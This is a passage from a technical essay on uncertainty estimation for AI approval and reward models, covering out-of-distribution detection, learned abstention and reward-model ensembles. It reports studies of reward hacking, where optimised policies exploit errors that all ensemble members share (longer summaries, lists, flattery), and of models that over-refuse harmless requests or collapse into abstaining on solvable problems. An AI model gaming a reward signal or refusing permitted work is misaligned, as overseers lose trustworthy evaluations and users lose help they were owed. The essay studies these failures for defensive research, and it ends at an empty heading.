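This gives a predicted chance of approval of 0.50 at 10 days, 0.88 at 20 days and 0.999 at 45 days. At 365 days, the predicted chance of rejection is about one in 10³¹. But the overseer might well refuse to delete a file that old, since it could be an archive, and the log contains no files of similar age. With the threshold of 0.999 that Chow's rule gave for costly errors, this reviewer would ask about every file in the log and approve every file older than 45 days.

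Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help here. It divides the exponent by a constant. With a constant of 10, the year-old file still gets 0.999 and still ranks as a safer approval than any file the overseer has judged.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves like this. The units of a ReLU network apply the function max(0, t). Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the moving point can't return to a region it has left, and eventually it stays in one for good. From then on, the output for class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k holds the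 slopes for that class. If k is the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, the confidence in it is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_l − v_k, x⟩ + a_l − a_k)), summing over the other classes l.

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the final region. No threshold on the output can detect such inputs, because the output is the same as for an easy familiar case.

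Other classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training points, and each bump fades with distance. Far from all the data, the outputs for every class approach zero, so the probabilities become equal. A file reviewer built this way would give the year-old file a probability of 0.5.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real images. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, each of their four standard networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

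The same caveat is stronger for text, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a command can't be scaled up like a numerical input. For such a model, the theorem gives a reason not to assume that confidence falls with distance from the training data, but it doesn't predict how confident the model will be about a new kind of action.

Training can lower the confidence on chosen inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and trained it to be uncertain on that version. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, it stayed at 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative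 Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the others far enough from the data. That would fix the overconfidence on the year-old file if the file is far enough from the data. The proof doesn't cover the unrequested deletion of a data file, which is a new combination of familiar features.

Language models can also state their confidence in words, but this is weak evidence when agents judge their own work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run. The paper also shows that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole run. If each of 20 steps is right 95%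 of the time, the chance that all are right is 36% when the errors are independent, and 95% when they always occur together.

### Density under a generative model

A generative model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, without reference to any label. For a coding reviewer, developers could fit a language model to the descriptions of logged actions. The score of a new description x is then its surprise in bits, summed over its tokens:

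s(x) = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

If the model gives a description a probability of one in a thousand, the score is about 10 bits. The threshold again comes from held-out familiar descriptions.

Long inputs get high total surprise scores even when nothing about them is unusual. At 2 bits per token, a routine 50-token command scores 100 bits and a routine 500-token script scores 1,000. Dividing by length corrects for this but can hide a small unusual part of a long input. If a 200-token script is routine except for one argument that carries 12 bits and points a deletion at the wrong folder, its average is 2.05 bits per token instead of 2.00, and no realistic threshold would flag it.

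Density also depends on everything in the text, including what the overseer doesn't care about. The requested edit in an unfamiliar programming language would score as very unfamiliar, though it needs no query. With only three yes/no features, the developers could count how often each of the eight kinds of action occurs and identify exactly the five kinds missing from the log. But almost every real command is new as a string, so the generative model has to generalize, and what gets flagged depends on how it does so. Hein and colleagues avoided generative models partly because others had found that these can rate data unlike their training data as typical.

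### Distance in the model's representation

Before a network produces its output, it turns the input into a vector of internal values, its representation. Developers can record this vector s for many familiar inputs, compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and score a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The inverse covariance makes the distance relative to how much familiar inputs vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A new input 10 units from the mean has a D² of 1 if it is displaced in the first direction and 100 if it is displaced in the second.

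Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this distance to look for reward hacking, in which a model trained against a reward model learns outputs that score highly but that people don't actually want. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through a narrow bottleneck. An encoder on top of a language model outputs a mean and a spread for each of 128 or 256 numbers, the system samples a vector s from them, and a small network computes the reward from s alone. Training maximizes

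log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · KL,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The KL term measures how far the distribution of s for each response departs from a standard Gaussian that ignores the response. Any information that s keeps about the response therefore has a price, and the encoder learns to keep only what helps predict the human choice. Miao and colleagues found that β = 0.1 worked best.

The test for reward hacking then has four steps.

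1. Collect responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute μ and Σ from their representations.
2. Compute D² for each response from the model during or after reinforcement learning.
3. Convert D² to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary response would score at least as high. If ordinary representations are Gaussian with d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.
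4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

With 128 dimensions, ordinary responses have an average D² of 128, and the cutoff for p = 0.01 is about 168. If training has changed nothing, about 1% of responses should exceed it.

Miao and colleagues also discard extreme samples to make the ordinary responses look more Gaussian. This shrinks Σ, so more than 1% of ordinary responses probably exceed the cutoff. Developers who need a reliable false-alarm rate could set the cutoff from held-out ordinary responses instead of the chi-squared formula.

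### What InfoRM's experiments found

The experiments covered 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or went off topic. On every model and dataset, hacked responses lay much further from the earlier outputs than normal ones did. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better results than continuing.

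The result depends on both the bottleneck and the distance measure. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily in InfoRM's representation when distance was Euclidean.

Miao and colleagues also subtract γ times the distance D from the reward during training, with γ = 0.1. A response with a reward of 5.0 at distance 20 counts as 3.0, and one with a reward of 4.5 at a more typical distance of 11 counts as 3.4, so training favours the second. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's word choices. For Llama3-8B on prompts about harmful requests, InfoRM won 25.1% of comparisons and lost 27.3% without the distance penalty, and won 42.1% and lost 18.8% with it.

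InfoRM itself was somewhat more accurate than the ordinary reward model on unfamiliar data. With Llama2-7B, it was 68.7% accurate on RewardBench, a test set unlike its training data, compared with 64.9% for the ordinary model. On familiar data, the two were within half a percentage point of each other.

These experiments are good evidence that the distance tracks the visible faults GPT-4 was checking for, but much weaker evidence about errors GPT-4 would not detect, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the answers.

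### Whether a large distance means a wrong reward

There is a theoretical reason to distrust the reward far from past outputs. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the representation, and many sets of weights fit the human comparisons about equally well. The lowest reward that any of these sets gives a response with features h is

θ̂ᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where θ̂ holds the best-fitting weights and B sets how wide a range of alternatives to consider. Measured from the mean, the second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. It plays nearly the same role as the length of Qx in KWIK regression, since both are large where the labelled data leave a linear rule undetermined. Under these assumptions, distance really does indicate that the overseer's answer is unknown. The derivation also needs the labelled comparisons to come from the same distribution as the earlier outputs,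 and it fails if the reward depends on something the bottleneck has removed.

Even then, an undetermined reward may be correct. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change a model's outputs, and a model that learns to write much better answers will also move away from its earlier ones. D² is the same for a displacement in either direction, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline. When the distance is large, it is therefore better to ask a person about the response than to reject it.

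A small distance does not guarantee that the reward model's scores are accurate. If the reward model overrates flattery and the original model sometimes flattered users, training can make every response flattering without producing any that are unlike those seen before.

The number of dimensions makes this worse. If a response is ordinary in 127 of the 128 dimensions, those contribute about 127 to D² on average. To reach the cutoff of 168, the remaining dimension has to contribute 41, a displacement of about 6.4 standard deviations. In a million ordinary responses, the largest displacement in that dimension would typically be about 5 standard deviations. Training could therefore push one feature further than in any of the reward model's training data, and most of the responses would still pass the test. Developers could catch this by also testing the average displacement in each direction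 over many responses.

### Training a model to answer "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain as one of its answers. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small reviewer model from the company Simple Machine Mind that outputs YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Its training data include cases labelled TBD because the evidence was incomplete or contradictory. In use, the system takes the most probable label if one of the three reaches its threshold, and defers otherwise. The operator can raise the thresholds for risky work without retraining the model.

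The reviewer was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.80 for TBD, 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO, so deferral was the hardest label to learn. The reviewer also learns when to defer from past examples, so it may not label a case TBD if the case is unlike all the TBD examples.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without such labels. The usual scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that the common choice of λ = 1 fixes this threshold at 0.5.

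Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how the penalty for wrong answers affects a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered and abstained on 2%. At that accuracy, always answering would earn a higher expected reward than always abstaining for any penalty below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

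| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Abstentions on 500 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3%, in two runs |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more, in two runs |

With the two lower penalties, the model answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was too low to justify answering. With the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It was selective only with the penalty of 2.93, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of the eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

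At the start of that run, the penalty favoured abstaining, since answering would have lost the model about 0.17 points per problem on average. But practice raised its accuracy above 75% within 40 steps, before it stopped answering. At a penalty of 9.38, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. The selective result comes from a single run and depended on the model improving before it stopped answering.

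Bottman and Oblomkov ran another experiment that is closer to code review. A model with 3 billion parameters read a Python function and either approved it or called it buggy and supplied an input meant to make it fail. Approving always earned a reward of 0.3, while calling the function buggy earned a reward r if a check confirmed the failure. Before training, the model caught 66% of the buggy functions and approved 80% of the correct ones.

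| Reward r for a confirmed bug | Buggy programs caught after 100 steps | Correct programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.82 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.23 | 93% | 45% |

Its bug reports were initially valid 73.5% of the time. At r = 0.39, the average reward for an attempt was 0.285, slightly less than the guaranteed 0.3, and the model stopped trying. At r = 1.23, it learned to reject more than half of the correct programs as buggy. Each row is a single run, but a reviewer would be hard to tune if a threefold change in one reward took it from approving everything to rejecting most correct programs.

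### Why a penalty can silence a model

The collapse into abstention happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training it to abstain on hard questions also makes it more likely to abstain on easy ones. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the collapse would not happen if every question had its own adjustable tendency to answer.

Once the model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If it answers with probability a, the learning signal from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and about 0.001 at a = 0.001. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the learning signal from this penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks at the same rate. The training curve doesn't reveal the problem, because the average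 reward is negative when the model answers too often and rises towards zero as it stops answering, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps in Che and colleagues' tests, language models stopped answering questions that they could still solve.

GRPO, a common training method, can also change the penalty unintentionally. It samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose seven responses out of eight abstain and one answers wrongly. After rescaling, the wrong answer scores −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 100. If the eighth response is correct instead, it scores +2.65. The threshold for answering therefore drops to 0.5, whereas a designed penalty of 4.5 should have set it at 0.82.

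Rescaling can do the opposite harm early in training. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores highest, and *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups can drive a model into an "abstention trap" before it has found the correct answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes abstaining on answerable questions, and accuracy on those questions dropped sharply without the penalty. Pan and colleagues instead adjust the learning signal for abstention according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. This beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

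Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, which earns a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 and reporting 1 earns 0.70. The system abstains only in use, when c falls below a threshold. In their experiments, this increased coverage, accuracy and calibration together. It also lets developers change the threshold freely, whereas a model trained with a fixed penalty generally needs retraining when errors become more or less harmful, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out.

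All these rewards teach the model which training questions it tends to get wrong, but they don't train it to abstain on kinds of action that never appeared in training. When it reports its confidence on such actions, it can extrapolate as badly as the file reviewer did.

### AUROC when novelty is rare

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two novel inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

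Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can hide poor performance at the threshold that matters. Hein and colleagues used the confidence of a standard CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.85. At a threshold with 5% false alarms, this method missed 78% of the house numbers. On noise altered to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC was 0.035, so the network rated almost all of this noise as more familiar than real photographs.

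AUROC also doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are novel, and a detector flags 95% of the novel actions and 5% of the rest. It flags 95 novel actions and 4,995 familiar ones, so only 1.9% of the flagged actions are novel. If half of the agent's actions were novel, 95% of the flagged actions would be novel.

This detector is excellent by the usual standard. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of novel and familiar actions follow bell curves of the same width. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

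| False-alarm rate | Novel actions caught | Total flags | Share of flags that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 1,082 | 7.7% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 100 | 50% |

A detector can be useful even when few of its flags are for novel actions. Suppose the model would have wrongly approved half of the novel actions. At 5% false alarms, the overseer then answers 5,090 queries and prevents about 47 bad actions, or one for about every 107 queries. This is worthwhile if an error does as much harm as a thousand interruptions, but only if the overseer reads every query carefully. The overseer would see about 53 routine queries for each novel one, enough to cause the fatigue seen in Anthropic's testers. A more informative evaluation would set the number of queries to what the overseer can answer with care, and report how many novel actions the detector catches within that limit.

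A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that an old threshold still works. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a model that judged whether a conclusion followed from given rules. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which taught it to claim that nearly every conclusion followed. The same classifier still distinguished the changed models' true claims from false ones with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original threshold it accepted 55% to 98% of the conclusions that did not follow.

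## Ensembles, and why their members agree on wrong answers

Another way to detect missing knowledge is to train several approval models, called an ensemble, on the same labels and compare their answers. If the models disagree about an action, the labels probably don't determine the answer. Developers therefore treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. When it is high, they query the overseer, reject the action or lower its score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant method.

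### A sample of the version space

The enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning keeps every rule that fits the labels and abstains whenever two of them disagree. Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of labels, so an ensemble compares a few. The members usually start as copies of one pretrained language model. Developers give each copy a new final layer with random weights and fine-tune it, sometimes on a different random subset of the labels. In versions that need less compute, the members share nearly the whole network and differ only in a small output layer, or "head".

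An ensemble with few members can miss a disagreement that the full version space contains. Suppose a tenth of the rules that fit the coding reviewer's log would reject deleting a data file when nobody requested it. If training picked among the fitting rules at random, all five members of an ensemble would approve the deletion 59% of the time. With 42 members, that would fall to about 1%.

But training favors some rules over others. "Reject what is irreversible" and "reject what leaves the project" fit the log equally well, and if the second rule is easier for networks to learn, every member may learn it. If they all do, they will all approve the deletion, however many there are.

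### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, Rₖ of k reward models into one reward:

- Mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: the smallest Rᵢ
- Variance-penalised: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The constant λ sets how much disagreement costs. Here are the results for three invented responses, with five members and λ = 0.5.

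| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Overrated by one member | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Overrated by every member | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The mean rule ranks the response that one member overrates above the sound one, and the two cautious rules correct this. The response that every member overrates ranks first under all three rules. A system that queries the overseer only when members disagree would accept that response without a query.

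The scores also need a common zero point. Reward models learn from comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 3 to all of one member's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions but can change which member gives the lowest score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this with a small training penalty that keeps the two rewards in each comparison centred on zero.

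### Disagreement as a guide to queries

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement among ensemble members shows which labels are worth collecting. The main model had 417 million parameters and learned from people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. All the members started from the same pretrained model but had different random final layers. For each member, a coin flip decided whether each comparison counted double or not at all, so the members learned from different halves of the data.

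The learner could ask for 4,096 labels. For each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and chose among them by one of four methods:

- pick any of the 16
- pick the one with the least confident prediction
- pick the one on which the members' predictions varied most
- choose a member at random and pick the comparison to which it gave the highest reward

Over five runs, none of the other methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

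Low confidence may have been a poor guide because people often disagree about summaries. The least confident predictions then tend to be cases like the helper file, where another label would be close to random. Using the variance among ensemble members was supposed to avoid this problem by isolating the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

To find out why it didn't help, Gleave and Irving needed known probabilities, so they trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from that model. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the first model's and how much the ensemble's members disagreed. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation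 in error.

Overall confidence was nevertheless well calibrated. A model can achieve this by learning that people are divided about most pairs of summaries, even if it can't identify which of its predictions are unreliable because of missing data. Good calibration is therefore little evidence that an approval model will query people about the right cases.

The experiment covered one task and small models, and the existing pool may have held few especially informative comparisons. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and others found a similar method helpful on about three quarters of tasks. Gleave and Irving suspect that pretraining explains the difference. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its starting point, but this also keeps ensemble members that share a starting point close to one another.

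Disagreement can be a poor guide even when the aim is only to catch errors. In simulations with a fixed amount of human review, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that disagreement alone caught fewer errors than entropy. Entropy also flags cases with random labels, which are worth reviewing when the goal is to correct mistakes. The simulated ensemble members shared some error, but only simple Gaussian error.

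### Ensembles against reward hacking

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles under optimisation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. Finally, they generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

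With correct labels, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single small model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gain was up to about 75%. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The mean rule did overoptimise with wrong labels. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

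Ensembles probably work less well than these results suggest. Coste and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, whereas people's mistakes often favour a particular kind of response. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles.

To measure the effect of pretraining directly, they also pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all about equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best more than half the time.

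Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. With the largest models and the mean rule, the summary the ensemble chose beat one from the original policy on 90% of prompts. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run achieved 87.3%, and a single reward model averaged 85.3%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' results.

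None of this prevented reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies developed even when they trained against separately pretrained ensembles:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, up from roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the original also doubled.
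- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The members' scores agreed that these changes were improvements, so neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement could discourage them.

### What disagreement measures

A short calculation shows how an ensemble can be both wrong and unanimous. Suppose each of n members gives a response its true value plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is not negative, each error can be written as

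eᵢ = c + uᵢ,

where c is common to all members and has variance ρσ², and uᵢ is private to member i and has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

The common part cancels when we subtract one member's score from another's. The expected variance among the members, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, is therefore

σ²(1 − ρ).

Averaging the scores shrinks the private parts but leaves the common part intact. The variance of the mean's error is

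σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Correlation ρ, with n = 10 | Variance among members | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.50σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.20σ² | 0.82σ² |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00σ² |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the members agree more and their average becomes less accurate. With ρ = 0.8, the typical spread is 0.45σ and the typical error of the mean is 0.91σ, so a developer who used the spread to estimate the error would underestimate it by about half. Adding members hardly helps, because the variance of the mean's error never falls below 0.8σ².

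*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same relationship with n in the denominator of the first variance, and expresses it as an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. In the paper's tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56.

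The table compares averages over many cases, but a system has to decide case by case whether to query. If the errors are normally distributed with the same σ and ρ on every case, the spread of the predictions on a given case carries no information about the error of their mean. Disagreement can identify bad predictions only if the common and private errors tend to be large on the same cases.

Disagreement among ensemble members may track error on familiar inputs but not on new ones. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predict what an agent will observe next. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the agent followed its usual policy, but only 0.027 when it acted at random. These models didn't predict approval, but an approval model faces the same problem when an agent starts doing unfamiliar things.

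A fixed bias common to all members doesn't affect the spread of their scores. If five members all score a response 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 1 with every member overrating it by 7. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that any change in the true quality, matched by an opposite change in every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. No statistic computed from the scores alone can therefore detect the shared error.

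Enlarging an ensemble does not remove a bias that its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce reward hacking. If the members share a bias, however, the trained policy converges on the best policy for the biased reward.

Developers can still measure confident errors if they have labels showing which response is better. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around the ensemble's mean reward, with a width proportional to the spread. It calls a comparison confidently false if the worse response's interval lies entirely above the better one's, as with rewards of 6 ± 1 for the worse response and 3 ± 1 for the better one. The measured rate of confidently false comparisons holds only for the kinds of comparison in the test set.

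### Where shared errors come from

One reason ensemble members agree on wrong answers is that they usually start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues took the responses that one reward model rated highest and had other reward models score them. Models from the same pretraining run as the first rated these responses more highly than models from different runs did, so the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to make the same mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces biases in reward models to the language models they are built on.

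Sharing more of the network makes this worse. If five heads take the same internal vector as input, they can't disagree about anything the vector leaves out. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined such an ensemble in a model of robot motion. Replacing it with five separately trained networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of two. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and at equal size the improvement was too small for the test to confirm.

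Labels are another source of shared error. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that simply copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought that labellers, pressed for time, had preferred copied sentences because they were a quick sign of accuracy. Training two ensemble members on separate halves of those comparisons would not have helped, because both halves would contain the same preference.

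Members can also learn the same shortcut. Every network trained on the photographs in the tank parable could learn to measure brightness, whatever its random seed. In the factual-accuracy task, Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between ensembles with shared pretraining and those with separate pretraining. They suspect that all the models learned the simple strategy of rewarding short summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be false.

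The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers. The members may have learned to reward a feature that lists tend to have, such as a clear structure, and then kept rewarding it in answers very unlike their training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a general explanation of this kind. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but optimisation can move the policy far from it, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

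### How optimisation finds the shared errors

Rare errors matter little if actions arrive at random, but a policy trained or selected for high rewards finds them more often. Suppose every member of the ensemble confidently overrates one candidate action in 1,000, and that such an action gets the top score whenever it is among the candidates. If the system generates K independent candidates and takes the best, the chance that it selects an overrated one is

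1 − 0.999ᴷ.

This is about 1% for the best of 10, 10% for the best of 100 and 63% for the best of 1,000. For the 12,500 responses that Coste and colleagues generated, it would be practically 100%. The reward model is the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from more search. An agent that keeps proposing alternatives until the reviewer approves one is searching in the same way.

Penalising disagreement changes which errors the search finds. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is overrated by a single member and one in 10,000 by every member. A strong penalty eliminates the first group. But if the system then picks the best of 10,000 candidates, there is still about a 63% chance that it picks one that every member overrates, and the ensemble will show no disagreement about that candidate.

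Afrin and Shihab derive a limit for less extreme errors. If the mean's error has thin tails, like a bell curve, and variance v, then the selected response is overrated on average by at most

√(2v ln K),

apart from any constant error that applies equally to all responses to the prompt. With ρ = 0.8, replacing one reward model with ten lowers this limit by 9%. Increasing the search from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises it by 73%. The limit also assumes that the errors stay well behaved as the search adapts to earlier scores, and Afrin and Shihab say that this can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble.

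They also tested five judges on mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a weak model. Averaging the five judges' scores reduced overrating of the selected answers and led to slightly better selections than using a single judge. But selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, while about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules gave a correct answer on 10.8%, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

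### When the penalty assumes its own conclusion

Penalising disagreement works if disagreement tracks error, and some recent methods make this an explicit assumption. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that the expected error in the reward is no greater than some increasing function of two quantities. These are the disagreement σₘ among an ensemble's value estimates and the disagreement σₕ among human raters. The agent then ranks actions by

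J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average estimated value and λ, α and β are weights. With λ = α = β = 1, an action worth 8 with σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 2 counts as 2, so the agent prefers an undisputed action worth 3.

Singha tested this in small grid worlds with "trap" squares that offered misleading rewards. In the largest grid, the agent entered traps 93.6% less often than a standard learner. But its average reward was only 1.23, even though reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. Singha attributes the low figure to the trap rewards the agent missed, but the agent may also have rarely reached the goal. Three simulated annotators replaced human raters. If the ensemble and the annotators had all agreed on a trap's misleading reward, the formula would not have discounted it.

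The formula also mishandles negative values, because dividing a negative number brings it closer to zero. An action worth −10 with a total uncertainty of 1 counts as −5 and beats an action certain to be worth −6. Many reward models produce negative scores, and for those scores the discount would favour uncertain actions.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show how well a penalty can work when its assumption holds. They trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data and found that the models' scores for the same answer varied widely. Their method lets a policy change less where the variance is high. In a simulated choice among three options, it cut the chance of ending up worse than the original policy from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation gave each option an independent error with zero mean and known variance, so it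 excluded any bias shared by the whole ensemble.

Another cautious strategy is to keep the policy close to its starting point before optimising it against the ensemble. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They trained a model at three levels of caution on AI-generated preference ratings, then optimised each version against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The most cautious version's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them the most.

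This is weak evidence that caution causes reward hacking, and it comes from three settings and one family of models. The proposed explanation is that caution makes responses less varied, but the measured variety hardly differed between the versions, and the proof in the appendix implies the opposite effect. The experiment is more useful as a sign that distance from the training data can rise while disagreement between ensemble members falls, or the reverse, so developers can't substitute one for the other.

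### Making the members differ

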